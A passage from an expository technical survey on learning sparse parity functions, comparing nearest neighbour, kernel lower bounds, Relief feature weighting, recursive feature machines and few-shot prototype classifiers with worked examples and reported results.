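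Hajnal, Liu and Turán (2020), in *Nearest neighbor representations of Boolean functions*, asked how many stored points the rule needs to classify every string correctly. For the parity of all n bits, where no bit is irrelevant, it needs all 2^n strings. If a string is stored, each string one bit away has the opposite label, and so has a stored neighbour with the wrong label at distance 1. Only an exact copy could be closer, so that string must be stored too. The same argument then applies to its neighbours, and so on until every string is stored.

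The number of stored points falls to n + 1 if they can have fractional coordinates. Hajnal and colleagues place them along the diagonal of the cube, at (0, …, 0), (1/n, …, 1/n), …, (1, …, 1). A string with k ones is closest to the point whose coordinates are all k/n, so labelling that point with the parity of k classifies every string correctly. Nearest neighbour can therefore represent parity compactly, but most of the stored points are not bit strings and so cannot be training examples.

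### An earlier calculation for conjunctions

*Average-Case Analysis of a Nearest Neighbor Algorithm* (Langley and Iba, 1993) derives the accuracy of nearest neighbour as a function of the numbers of training examples, relevant bits and irrelevant bits. The paper assumes uniformly random bits and correct labels, and checks the predicted learning curves by experiment. But its analysis is for conjunctions, so the formulas do not apply to parity.

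A conjunction has a prototype, the pattern that satisfies all its conditions, and the effect of a differing bit depends on how far the query is from that prototype. Langley and Iba therefore calculate two distances, from the query to the prototype and from the query to the nearest stored example. For example, the target might be the AND of two bits among ten, with a nearest neighbour that differs from the query in one bit. If both relevant bits of the query are 0, the neighbour always has the right label, because changing one of them still leaves the AND at 0. If one relevant bit is 1, the neighbour is right 90% of the time, and if both are 1, it is right 80% of the time. The average is 90%, compared with 80% for parity.

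Under parity, changing any one relevant bit reverses the label for every query. This makes the calculation simpler, because there is only one distance to consider, but each difference is more damaging. An unrelated example has the same label as the query 62.5% of the time under the AND of two bits, but only 50% of the time under parity.

### Kernels and the parity of every bit

Nearest neighbour uses one example and ignores the rest. Kernel methods use them all. A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum over the training examples:

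f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_N K(x, x_N).

The sign of f(x) gives the class. Training sets the constant b and the weights α from the labels, but the kernel stays fixed. Support vector machines, for example, use weights that separate the two classes by a wide margin. Attention classifiers, covered later, also predict with a weighted vote, using a softmax to turn similarities into weights.

The most common kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−distance²/σ²), where the width σ determines how quickly similarity falls with the distance between two points. For strings of zeros and ones, the squared distance equals the Hamming distance D, so the kernel is γ^D with γ = exp(−1/σ²). Every differing bit multiplies the similarity by the same factor γ, whether or not that bit is relevant.

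Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, proved that a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 2^(n−1) examples with non-zero weights to compute the parity of all n bits. That is 16,384 examples for 15 bits and about 537 million for 30. The proof first considers a machine without the constant term b and shows that every string then needs a weight with the same sign as its label.

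1. With one bit, there are two strings, and f must be positive at one and negative at the other. That requires a positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second.
2. With more bits, pair each string ending in 0 with the string that differs only in its last bit, and call their weights a and a′. For any query ending in 0, the second string is one bit further away than the first, so the pair acts like a single example with weight a + γa′.
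3. The strings ending in 0 form a parity problem with one bit fewer. If the result already holds for that problem, a + γa′ must have the sign of the first string's label. By the same reasoning for queries ending in 1, a′ + γa must have the opposite sign.
4. Since γ is between 0 and 1, both conditions can hold only if a and a′ each have the sign of their own string's label. Neither can be 0.

The constant b can reduce the number of examples needed by at most half. Every string has the same collection of distances to the others, so adding b has the same effect as adding the same weight to all 2^n strings. If two strings with opposite labels both started with weight 0, they would end up with equal weights, which contradicts step 4. So all 2^(n−1) strings with at least one of the labels must have non-zero weights.

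The theorem assumes that all the Gaussians have the same width and that their centres are bit strings, as they are when the centres are training examples. It also assumes that the machine classifies every string correctly, so the theorem alone does not rule out a fairly accurate machine with far fewer examples. If the centres can be anywhere, n + 1 Gaussians are enough, placed along the same diagonal that Hajnal and colleagues use.

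*The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), a longer report by the same researchers, includes an experiment in which the machine did not have to be perfect. They trained a support vector machine on 4,000 of the 32,768 strings of 15 bits and tested it on 20,000 others. It was wrong 90% of the time. They chose a width at which each differing bit divides the similarity by about 55, so the nearest example largely determined the prediction. Slightly under 90% of the test strings had a training example at distance 1, which always has the opposite label when every bit is relevant. Reversing the machine's answers would have made them right 90% of the time, but only because the training strings were so dense. In all their parity experiments, the error on new strings was at least 50%.

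Bengio and colleagues criticise the assumption that similar inputs should have similar labels, which is the only guidance a Gaussian kernel provides. They do not conclude that parity is unlearnable. Parity has a very short description, so a learner biased towards short programs could find it from few examples.

The theorem also does not establish how many extra examples are needed because of irrelevant bits. Fixing the irrelevant bits of the query turns sparse parity into the full parity of k bits, for which the theorem gives a lower bound of only 2^(k−1) examples. That bound does not depend on n, and a set of examples with identical irrelevant bits could come close to it. A different argument is needed to find how many extra examples are required when the irrelevant bits are random.

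### A kernel suited to two relevant bits

A kernel can treat all bits alike and still do much better than nearest neighbour. Suppose two of ten bits are relevant. To compare two strings, the kernel can count how many of the 45 pairs of positions have the same parity in both, and subtract the number that don't. The result depends only on the Hamming distance between the strings. At distance 1, 36 pairs match and nine do not, so the similarity is 27. At distance 4, 21 match and 24 do not, so the similarity is −3 and an example counts slightly against its own label. This is correct because strings at distance 4 share a label only 47% of the time.

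To classify a query, the method multiplies each example's label (+1 or −1) by its similarity to the query and adds the results. The total is the sum of 45 parts, one for each pair of positions. The relevant pair contributes one unit towards the correct label for every example, or 100 units for 100 examples. The other 44 pairs contribute 4,400 units with random signs, which mostly cancel and typically leave about 66 units in either direction.

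The kernel therefore predicts the correct label about 94% of the time, compared with 77% for nearest neighbour on the same number of examples. It does better because it also uses the weak evidence in distant examples. Its accuracy is about 77% with 20 bits, 64% with 40 and 56% with 100.

A kernel that compares pairs of bits becomes less accurate as irrelevant bits are added, because they add more wrong pairs. A string of 100 bits has 4,950 pairs, and the kernel gives them all equal weight, even if one clearly fits the labels best. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of pairs, so doubling the length of the string requires about four times as many examples. For k relevant bits in a string of n, the number of possible sets is C(n, k), which grows as n^k when k is fixed.

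### The lower bound for sparse parity

No other choice of kernel avoids this growth. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, measures the squared difference between the prediction and the true label, written as +1 or −1. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. To guarantee an expected error of at most ε for every possible set of k relevant bits, a kernel method needs at least

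N ≥ (1 − ε) · C(n, k)

examples. The argument is short. Once the training strings are known, but before their labels are, every prediction the method could make is a weighted sum of the same N functions, one for each example. These sums form a space of at most N dimensions. The C(n, k) possible parities are uncorrelated with one another, so they point in C(n, k) perpendicular directions, and an N-dimensional space can capture at most N units of their total squared length. On average, a parity therefore keeps at least 1 − N/C(n, k) of its squared length outside the space, where no choice of weights can reach it.

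A kernel designed to favour certain bits could do well on some sets of relevant bits, but it would have to do worse on others. If the kernel treats all bits alike and the examples are uniformly random, every set is equally difficult and the bound applies to each one. On the 1,000 training strings of 40 bits in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, any such kernel would have an expected squared error of at least 0.90, because there are 9,880 possible triples. With three relevant bits among 1,000, even halving the error would take about 83 million examples, whereas testing every triple identifies the right one from 34 examples.

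The same reasoning applies if the experimenter chooses the training strings before seeing the labels. Hsu contrasts kernel methods, which gain no comparable advantage from choosing their inputs, with other algorithms, some of which can then learn a sparse parity in polynomial time from a number of examples polynomial in k and log n.

### Why the bound is milder than the result for full parity

With three relevant bits, the bound grows as a power of n, while the result for full parity grows exponentially.

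| Bits | Number of three-bit parities, C(n, 3) | 2^(n−1), for the parity of every bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 512 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 524,288 |
| 40 | 9,880 | about 550 billion |

The difference comes from the number of relevant bits, which stays at three in one column and rises with n in the other. The learnability measure that Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) define in *The Eigenlearning Framework* helps explain why this matters. A function's learnability is its overlap with the kernel method's prediction when that function is the target. For a parity, it ranges from 0 if the method learns nothing to 1 if it learns the function completely. Summed over all 2^n parities, learnability cannot exceed N, the number of training examples, and the kernel determines how this total is divided among the parities.

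A kernel that depends only on Hamming distance treats parities of the same size equally, so the C(n, k) parities of k bits each receive an equal share of at most N/C(n, k). This gives the polynomial bound again. It gives no useful limit for the parity of all n bits, since there is only one parity of that size.

The exponential result also depends on these kernels favouring small parities. Simon and colleagues consider rotation-invariant kernels, whose values stay the same when both inputs are rotated together. These include the Gaussian kernel and the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide neural network whose weights barely change during training. When n is odd, every parity of an odd number of bits receives at least as large a share as the full parity. There are 2^(n−1) of them, so the full parity receives at most N/2^(n−1). With 4,000 examples of 15-bit parity, the squared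 error must be at least 0.57. For a three-bit parity, the same ordering guarantees at least as large a share only to single bits and other triples, which are far fewer.

This also covers machines that are only approximately right, which the theorem about Gaussians does not. But it still concerns squared error, and a prediction can have the correct sign while being much too small. For example, the pair-counting kernel reaches 64% accuracy on 40-bit strings with 100 examples, although its squared error must be at least 0.87. That error alone might suggest that the kernel had learned almost nothing.

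Bounds on the error rate itself are harder to prove. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, explain that strong error bounds for kernel methods on a specific class of functions would have major consequences for the theory of circuits. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, did prove such a bound for the neural tangent kernel on a close relative of two-bit parity. In their data, two coordinates form the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the label depends on which of the two is non-zero. The other coordinates are random bits. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees turns the rule into XOR.

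Wei and colleagues show that the kernel's error rate stays above a fixed constant unless the number of examples grows at least as fast as n². The best solution for a small network with a penalty on large weights needs only a number of examples proportional to n. They attribute this difference to the kernel's use of infinitely many random features of the input. With few examples, the kernel can fit the training labels only by relying heavily on features that mix in the random bits, and those features generalise poorly.

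*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) compares the neural tangent kernel with an ordinary two-layer network on sparse parity. The network's test error was 10,000 to a million times lower. On smooth target functions, where nearby inputs do have similar values, the kernel did as well as the network or better.

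## Learning how much each bit should count in a comparison

Nearest neighbour fails on long strings because every bit counts equally. A weighted distance gives each bit a weight and adds up the weights of the bits where two strings differ. If the irrelevant bits have weight 0, only the k relevant bits out of n affect the distance. Nearest neighbour then needs only a stored example that matches the query on those k bits, and the chance that N random examples include none is (1 − 2^−k)^N. With two relevant bits among 100 and 100 examples, that chance is less than one in a trillion, so nearest neighbour would almost always be right, compared with 53% of the time under equal weights.

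The weights of the irrelevant bits only have to be small, not exactly zero. Suppose each relevant bit has weight 1 and each of the m irrelevant bits has weight w. An example that matches the query on every relevant bit is at a distance of at most w·m, and any other example is at a distance of at least 1. Any w below 1/m therefore works as well as zero.

Finding the weight for each bit is the hard part. A wrapper could test candidate weights by retraining a classifier for each set, but other methods use less computation by getting the weights from comparisons between examples or from the slope of an initial, inaccurate predictor.

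### How Relief scores each bit

Kira and Rendell (1992), in *The Feature Selection Problem*, introduced Relief, the filter mentioned earlier. For bits, it works as follows.

1. Start every bit's score at 0 and pick a training example at random.
2. Find the nearest other example with the same label (the near-hit) and the nearest with the opposite label (the near-miss), counting all bits equally.
3. Subtract 1 from the score of every bit in which the example and its near-hit differ. Add 1 to the score of every bit in which the example and its near-miss differ.
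4. Repeat for more examples, divide the scores by the number of examples used, and keep the bits that score above a threshold.

When two similar strings differ in a bit, that bit probably matters if their labels also differ and probably doesn't if their labels match. Relief doesn't use a bit's own correlation with the label, so it doesn't fail on parity the way a greedy tree does.

Suppose the training set contains all 32 strings of the five-bit task, where bits 3 and 5 are relevant. Each string's near-misses then differ from it in only one bit, which is relevant, and its near-hits differ from it in only one bit, which is irrelevant. Bits 3 and 5 share the added points and score +1/2 each, while bits 1, 2 and 4 share the subtracted points and score −1/3 each.

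Relief also works on the earlier table of eight examples, where bit 1 was the best single predictor despite being irrelevant. Example 7 is 00111 with label 0. Its near-hit is example 8 (01101), so bits 2 and 4 each lose a point. Its near-miss is example 3 (10011), so bits 1 and 3 each gain one. Bit 1's point is an error, but such errors mostly cancel over all eight examples. The average scores, with ties shared equally, are as follows.

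| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in which the bit matches the label | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Relief score | −0.17 | −0.58 | +0.23 | −0.58 | +0.10 |

Only the relevant bits have positive scores.

Relief needs some irrelevant bits or repeated examples to work on XOR. If the data are just the four two-bit strings, the only near-hit of 00 is 11, which differs in both bits. Each bit then loses 1 point for the near-hit and gains 1/2 point on average for the near-miss, so both relevant bits score −1/2.

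### Why the scores fade when examples are sparse

When the training set covers only a small part of the possible strings, near-hits and near-misses differ from the example in many bits. Suppose two bits are relevant. A near-miss must differ in exactly one of them, so each relevant bit differs half the time, however distant the near-miss is. A near-hit differs in neither relevant bit or in both. If it differs from the example in a quarter of all bits, it differs in both relevant bits about 10% of the time, so each relevant bit scores about 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. As the distance approaches half the bits, the 10% rises towards 50% and the score falls towards zero.

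For k relevant bits, let g = 1 − 2D/n, where D is the distance to the near-hit and near-miss. The expected score of a relevant bit is then close to

g^(k−1) · (1 − g²) / (1 − g^(2k)),

which is roughly g^(k−1) when g is small. Each additional relevant bit therefore multiplies the score by about g again. The next table gives the expected scores for 100 random examples.

| Bits | Typical distance to near-hit and near-miss | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
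|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 13 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

An irrelevant bit has an expected score slightly below zero, but with 100 examples its actual score typically differs from that by about 0.08. Two relevant bits stand out clearly among 20 bits but not among 100, because the highest score among the 98 irrelevant bits is also expected to be about 0.2. When five bits are relevant, their scores can't be distinguished from chance variation at any of the three lengths.

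With a fixed number of examples, g shrinks as 1/√n, while the chance variation shrinks as 1/√N. The number of examples Relief needs therefore grows roughly as n^(k−1). With two relevant bits, doubling the string length doubles the number of examples Relief needs but quadruples the number needed by the kernel that counts matching pairs.

Wrong labels do less damage to Relief than to Gaussian elimination. When neighbours are distant and each label is wrong with probability η, a relevant bit's score is multiplied by about (1 − 2η)², so 5% noise reduces it by about a fifth.

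### Measured results for Relief

Kira and Rendell described Relief as noise-tolerant and accurate even when features interact. They tested it on parity with and without noise in a companion paper, *A Practical Approach to Feature Selection* (Kira and Rendell, 1992), and reported that Relief learned faster than other feature selection methods and led to more accurate rules. Its running time grows linearly with the number of features, regardless of the rule being learned. John and colleagues reported that Relief found the relevant features of this parity task "most of the time", and that the task was simple because it contained no redundant features.

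John and colleagues also found that Relief's rankings varied considerably from run to run, because it picks its examples at random. They wrote a deterministic version, RelieveD, which uses every training example and all of its near-hits and near-misses. The scores in the table of eight examples come from that procedure. RelieveD removes the variation due to sampling, but chance patterns in a small training set can still affect the scores.

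Redundant features are a separate problem. In the Correlated XOR example, the label is the XOR of bits 1 and 2, and bit 4 is always the opposite of bit 2. Relief's procedure gives bit 1 a score of +1, bits 2 and 4 a score of 0, and the irrelevant bits 3 and 5 a score of −1. The nearest miss always differs in bit 1 rather than bit 2, because changing bit 2 also changes bit 4. RelieveD removed only features that scored below 0, so it would keep bits 1, 2 and 4, although only one of bits 2 and 4 is needed.

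ReliefF, which Kononenko introduced in 1994, averages over several near-hits and near-misses, commonly ten of each. Averaging reduces the effect of chance but brings in more distant neighbours. With 100 examples and two relevant bits among 100, a relevant bit's expected score falls from 0.21 to about 0.14, but the chance variation falls from 0.08 to about 0.03, so the relevant bits stand out better. Averaging over all the examples would reduce each relevant bit's expected score to zero, because on random strings the bit differs in half of all hits and half of all misses.

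Relief methods became popular in genetics, where a disease may depend on a combination of gene variants that have little effect separately. *Benchmarking Relief-Based Feature Selection Methods for Bioinformatics Data Mining* (Urbanowicz, Olson and colleagues, 2017) lists gene-gene interactions, noise and very large numbers of features among the difficulties of feature selection in this field. The formula above suggests that, with 1,000 bits and 1,000 examples, each relevant bit in a two-bit parity would score about 0.09, more than three times the chance variation. In a three-bit parity, each relevant bit would score about 0.009, which is far too little to notice.

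Moore and White's TuRF, a version of ReliefF designed for genetic data, repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring features and recalculates the scores. Deleting irrelevant bits brings the right neighbours closer. If TuRF removed 50 irrelevant bits from a string of 100, the expected score of two relevant bits would rise from 0.21 to 0.28. But if a relevant bit scored badly in an early round, TuRF would delete it permanently.

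### XOR categories in people and in ALCOVE

Psychologists developed a similar idea to explain how people learn categories. In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) used eight objects that varied in three two-valued dimensions, such as shape, size and colour. People learned from feedback to sort the objects into two categories of four. There are six basic ways to do this, which they called Types I to VI.

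In Type I, one dimension determines the category. Type II is the XOR of two dimensions. For example, black triangles and white squares belong to one category, white triangles and black squares to the other, and size is irrelevant (k = 2 and m = 1). Type VI is the parity of all three dimensions. In Types III, IV and V, at least one dimension alone correctly predicts the category of six of the eight objects.

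People found Type I easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III to V, and finally Type VI. They therefore learned Type II, an XOR rule, faster than categories that a single dimension partly predicts. Overall similarity cannot explain this. In Type II, two of the three objects that differ from a given object in one dimension belong to the other category, compared with an average of 1.5 in Type IV, so a learner that weighted all dimensions equally should find Type II harder. But if it ignored Type II's irrelevant dimension, it would have only four patterns to learn.

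Kruschke (1992) built this into a model called ALCOVE, which stores every object and learns an attention weight for each dimension. A new object activates each stored object by an amount that falls exponentially with the weighted distance between the two. The model then scores each category by summing these activations, each multiplied by a learned connection weight. After feedback, gradient descent adjusts both the connection weights and the attention weights to reduce the error.

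ALCOVE's attention update resembles Relief's. When a stored object supports the correct category, ALCOVE lowers its attention to the dimensions in which that object differs from the current one, so that the stored object would be more active next time. It raises attention to those dimensions when the stored object supports the wrong category. Relief uses only the nearest examples, while ALCOVE uses every stored object in proportion to its activation.

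Without attention learning, ALCOVE learned Type II much more slowly than people do. Adding it made Type II the second easiest type, and the model's order of difficulty then matched the human order. Attention learning helps little on Type VI because no dimension is irrelevant.

Kurtz and colleagues (2013) found that Type II was reliably easier for people than Type IV only when the instructions encouraged them to look for a rule. The task is also a very easy version of sparse parity, with one irrelevant dimension and all eight objects shown repeatedly. The results support the idea that people can learn to ignore a dimension that is irrelevant to an XOR, but not that they could find two relevant dimensions among dozens.

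### Weights from a predictor's own gradients

A kernel method can also learn its weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed recursive feature machines in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). Their method fits a kernel predictor, measures how strongly its output responds to each input feature, and uses those measurements to change the distance the kernel uses before fitting again.

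The distance uses a matrix M with one row and one column per bit. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) write the squared distance between x and z as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z). If M is diagonal, its diagonal entries are the weights of the individual bits. Off-diagonal entries let the method weight combinations of inputs, which is useful when the relevant features are not single coordinates. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives the steps for learning M.

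1. Start with M as the identity matrix, so that all bits count equally.
2. Fit a kernel predictor f to the labels, using the distance defined by M.
3. At each training example, calculate the gradient of f, which lists how fast the prediction changes with each input.
4. Multiply each gradient by itself to form a matrix and average these matrices over the examples. The result is the average gradient outer product.
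5. Replace M with this average raised to some power, commonly 1/2, and return to step 2.

The diagonal of the averaged matrix contains the mean squared derivative for each bit. A perfect predictor of the five-bit task is f = x₃x₅ in the ±1 coding. Its derivative with respect to x₃ is x₅, whose square is always 1, and likewise for bit 5, while the derivatives for the other bits are 0. The matrix would have the ideal weights, but they could not improve a predictor that is already perfect. The method is useful because the gradients of a poor predictor can already be larger for the relevant bits.

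Walker and colleagues suggest starting M partly from the covariance of the inputs instead of the identity matrix. In sparse parity, the input bits are independent and uniformly random, so they all have the same variance and no correlation, and only the labels carry information about which bits matter. Starting from the covariance would therefore make no difference apart from sampling noise.

### A worked example with 100 bits

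When two of 100 bits are relevant and there are 100 examples, the kernel that counts matching pairs is right only 56% of the time. In its prediction, each pair's coefficient is the pair's average agreement with the label. The relevant pair's coefficient is 1, while a wrong pair's is typically about 0.1 above or below zero, so its square averages 0.01.

For these predictions, a bit's mean squared derivative over random strings is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the pairs that contain it. This sum is 0.99 for an irrelevant bit, which belongs to 99 wrong pairs, and 1.98 for a relevant bit, which belongs to the relevant pair and 98 wrong ones. The relevant bits therefore receive twice the weight of the others, and chance changes these sums by only about 0.14.

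In the next round, each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two bits' weights, so the relevant pair counts four times as much as a pair of irrelevant bits. The results below are for 100 new examples per round.

| Round | Weight of a relevant bit compared with an irrelevant one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 19 | Over 99.9% |

With fixed equal weights, the same kernel would need about 27,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. The lower bound for kernel methods does not apply to the repeated procedure as a whole, because the kernel depends on the labels after the first round. However, the example is favourable because a kernel that compares only pairs of bits effectively has k = 2 built in, whereas Gaussian and similar kernels combine parities of many sizes.

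### How many examples the gradients need

*Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version that keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, so it learns one weight per bit. This method draws new examples in every round and adds a small constant to every weight. Without that constant, a weight that fell to zero would stay there, even if its bit were relevant.

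They prove that about n^(k−½) examples are enough when the target is a parity of k bits and n is large. A fixed kernel needs more, and Ganguli and Constantinescu put the number for the neural tangent kernel on the order of n^k. Ignoring constants, learning the weights therefore reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about √n, which is 10 for a string of 100 bits.

The saving comes from the first, inaccurate fit. Suppose N is about n^(k−1+δ), with δ between 0 and 1. The fit then recovers only about n^(δ−1) of the parity, so the squared derivative for a relevant bit is about n^(2δ−2). For an irrelevant bit, the error in the squared derivative is at most about 1/n. The relevant bits therefore stand out once δ exceeds ½, although the predictions remain poor until N reaches about n^k.

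Many other functions of a few bits are much easier to learn because they contain simpler parts. Zhu and colleagues trained kernel predictors on strings of n = 200 bits whose label was x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ plus a little noise. With about n^0.6 examples, or roughly 24, the gradients were enough to identify the three relevant bits. The fixed kernel still predicted poorly with n², or 40,000. Each relevant bit is correlated with the label on its own, so the first fit can use those correlations to find the bits in the three-way product. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves a related result for functions of a few hidden directions in the input, where the first fit's gradients can reveal the directions while its prediction error remains large.

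The leap complexity of a function measures how much help of this kind is available. It is the largest number of new bits a learner must find at once if it learns the function's terms in the best order. The function above has leap complexity 1, while a pure parity of k bits has leap complexity k because it has only one term. Zhu and colleagues also tested x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ with 100 bits, which has leap complexity 2. The learner must find the first pair without help from single bits, but can then use that pair to find the other two bits. Their method had a lower error than the neural networks they trained on the same task, although their theory suggests that networks should need fewer examples than the kernel method when the leap complexity exceeds 1.

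*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) directly tests the standard recursive feature machine on pure sparse parity, alongside a version that updates M by a different formula, derived from the weights of a neural network at the end of training. Both machines used a Gaussian kernel and ran for five rounds. Both learned the task, and their matrices were nearly identical and concentrated on the relevant bits. In one setting, with 25,000 examples and four relevant bits out of 50, the modified machine also reproduced the abrupt improvement that neural networks show on this problem.

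There are 230,300 possible sets of four bits among 50. With the same 25,000 examples, a fixed kernel that treated all bits alike would therefore have a squared error of at least 0.89. Testing every set would identify the right one from about 25 examples.

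## Class averages and attention over labelled examples

Relief and the recursive feature machine use a large training set to find one hidden subset of bits. If every task has a new subset, a classifier has only that task's few dozen labelled examples. One standard classifier for this situation averages the examples of each class, and another takes a weighted vote over the individual examples. In *Attentional Meta-learners for Few-shot Polythetic Classification*, Day, Viñas and colleagues (2022) analysed both on parity. Averaging removes the information that parity depends on. The vote keeps it, but each irrelevant bit adds noise.

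### Few-shot tasks and kinds of classes

In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on many few-shot tasks, which they called episodes. For each episode, they picked a few classes, drew a small support set of labelled examples and some queries from them, and adjusted the network to reduce its errors on the queries. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network gets information about a new task only from that task's support set.

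The new tasks usually contain new classes, such as letters from an unfamiliar alphabet. Day and colleagues were instead interested in new ways of classifying the same things. For example, stripes separate zebras from horses, but they mislead when the task is to separate horses, donkeys and zebras from big cats, because tigers have stripes too.

The terms "monothetic" and "polythetic" come from taxonomy. A class is monothetic if at least one attribute is both necessary and sufficient for membership. It is polythetic if membership depends on a combination of attributes, none of which is sufficient alone and none of which need be necessary. Parity of two or more bits is an extreme polythetic rule.

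Day and colleagues equate monothetic classes with threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a fixed value. This makes OR monothetic, because the single quantity min(x + y, 1) determines it. Of the 16 possible rules on two bits, 14 are threshold functions, and the exceptions are XOR and its opposite. The proportion falls quickly for longer strings. Of the about 4.3 billion rules on five bits, fewer than 34 million are threshold functions. These counts weight every rule equally, so they don't show how often threshold functions occur in real data.

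Their parity tasks follow the same plan. In each episode, k of the n positions are chosen at random as the relevant bits. The support set has five strings for each pattern of those bits, or 5 · 2^k in total, and the query set is the same size. With two relevant bits, each set has 20 strings.

### Two ways to use the support set

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) introduced Prototypical Networks, which are based on the prototype classifier. A neural network turns each input x into a list of numbers f(x), called its embedding. The classifier averages the embeddings of each class in the support set and assigns a query to the class whose average, called its prototype, is nearest to the query's embedding.

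Matching Networks, the method of Vinyals and colleagues, keep the examples separate. The prediction is a weighted sum of the support labels,

ŷ = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + a_N y_N,

where a_i is large if example i resembles the query. A softmax produces the weights: it computes exp(τ · similarity) for each example and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. The inverse temperature τ controls how strongly the vote favours the most similar examples. This is attention over examples. Attention over the positions within a string, which transformers can also use, is a different operation.

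With one example per class, the two methods are the same. With more, averaging often works better on natural images because it cancels variation within a class. On a standard image benchmark with five classes and five examples of each, Snell and colleagues reported 68% accuracy, compared with 55% for the best version of Matching Networks. Some of that gap comes from their choice of distance and training episodes.

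### The class averages of XOR coincide

In the ±1 coding, the two-bit patterns with even parity are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), which average to (0, 0). The patterns with odd parity are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which also average to (0, 0). The prototypes are the same point, so every query is equally far from both.

The eight five-bit examples in the earlier table also include irrelevant bits. Only bits 3 and 5 are relevant, and the class averages are as follows.

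| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of class 0 | ¼ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Average of class 1 | ¾ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The prototypes differ only in bit 1, which is irrelevant and happened to match the label in six of the eight rows. A prototype classifier would therefore predict that the label equals bit 1, and it would be right on 16 of the 32 possible strings. A larger support set would not help, because it would shrink the accidental difference in bit 1 and leave the averages of the relevant bits at ½ in both classes.

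A linear embedding cannot separate the averages either, because the average of the embedded strings is the embedding of the average string. Snell and colleagues expand the squared distance from f(x) to a prototype c as f(x)·f(x) − 2c·f(x) + c·c. The first term is the same for every class, so comparing two distances means comparing a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates with a threshold. The classifier is therefore a perceptron applied to the embedding, and Minsky and Papert's result on XOR holds for it.

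Snell and colleagues suggested that this does little harm because the embedding can learn all the non-linearity the task requires. That is reasonable if training covers the combinations of features that later tasks use. Parity over a changing subset can test what happens when training does not cover those combinations.

### One pseudo-feature for each possible subset

An embedding can make XOR easy by including the product x₁x₂ as a third number. The four possible inputs then move from the corners of a square to the corners of a tetrahedron, and a linear threshold can reproduce any of the 16 rules on two bits. Day and colleagues call the added number a pseudo-feature because the original bits already determine it.

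If bits 3 and 5 are relevant, the useful pseudo-feature is x₃x₅, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Every other product averages about 0 in both. The relevant pair changes from task to task but the embedding stays fixed after training, so the embedding has to contain a product for every pair that might be relevant. In general, it needs one for each of the C(n, k) possible sets of k bits out of n. There are 10 pairs among five bits, 45 among ten bits, and 210 sets of four among ten bits.

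A better choice of embedding cannot reduce its size much. Hsu's dimension argument, which also sets a minimum number of examples for kernel methods, shows that any embedding needs at least (1 − ε) · C(n, k) numbers for weighted sums of them to fit every k-bit parity with an average squared error of ε. For two-bit parities among ten bits, an embedding of ten numbers leaves an average squared error of at least 0.78, compared with 1 for always predicting 0.

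Like the bound on examples, this one is about squared error. For classification error, *Approximate is Good Enough*, which also linked such bounds to the theory of circuits, proves a much weaker result. If the label equals one of the n bits, the embedding needs a number of dimensions proportional to n for any fixed error rate below one half. The requirement of one pseudo-feature per subset has therefore been proved for fitting the label's value, but not for classifying correctly.

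### How accurate prototypes were

Day and colleagues trained Prototypical Networks on 10,000 episodes for each setting and averaged their accuracy over 1,000 new tasks. They varied the embedding length from 1 to n².

| Bits n | Relevant bits k | Support examples | Possible subsets | Accuracy with 1 number | With n numbers | With n² numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 57.6% | 73.6% | 90.4% |
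| 5 | 3 | 40 | 10 | 55.3% | 70.3% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 80 | 5 | 60.8% | 91.4% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 45 | 51.7% | 56.7% | 62.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 40 | 120 | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 4 | 80 | 210 | 50.1% | 50.4% | 50.6% |

The results for five bits fit the pseudo-feature account well. When four of the five bits are relevant, there are only five possible subsets, so an embedding of five numbers has room for all of them, and it reached 91%. When two or three bits are relevant, there are ten possible subsets, and the same embedding reached only 70% to 74%.

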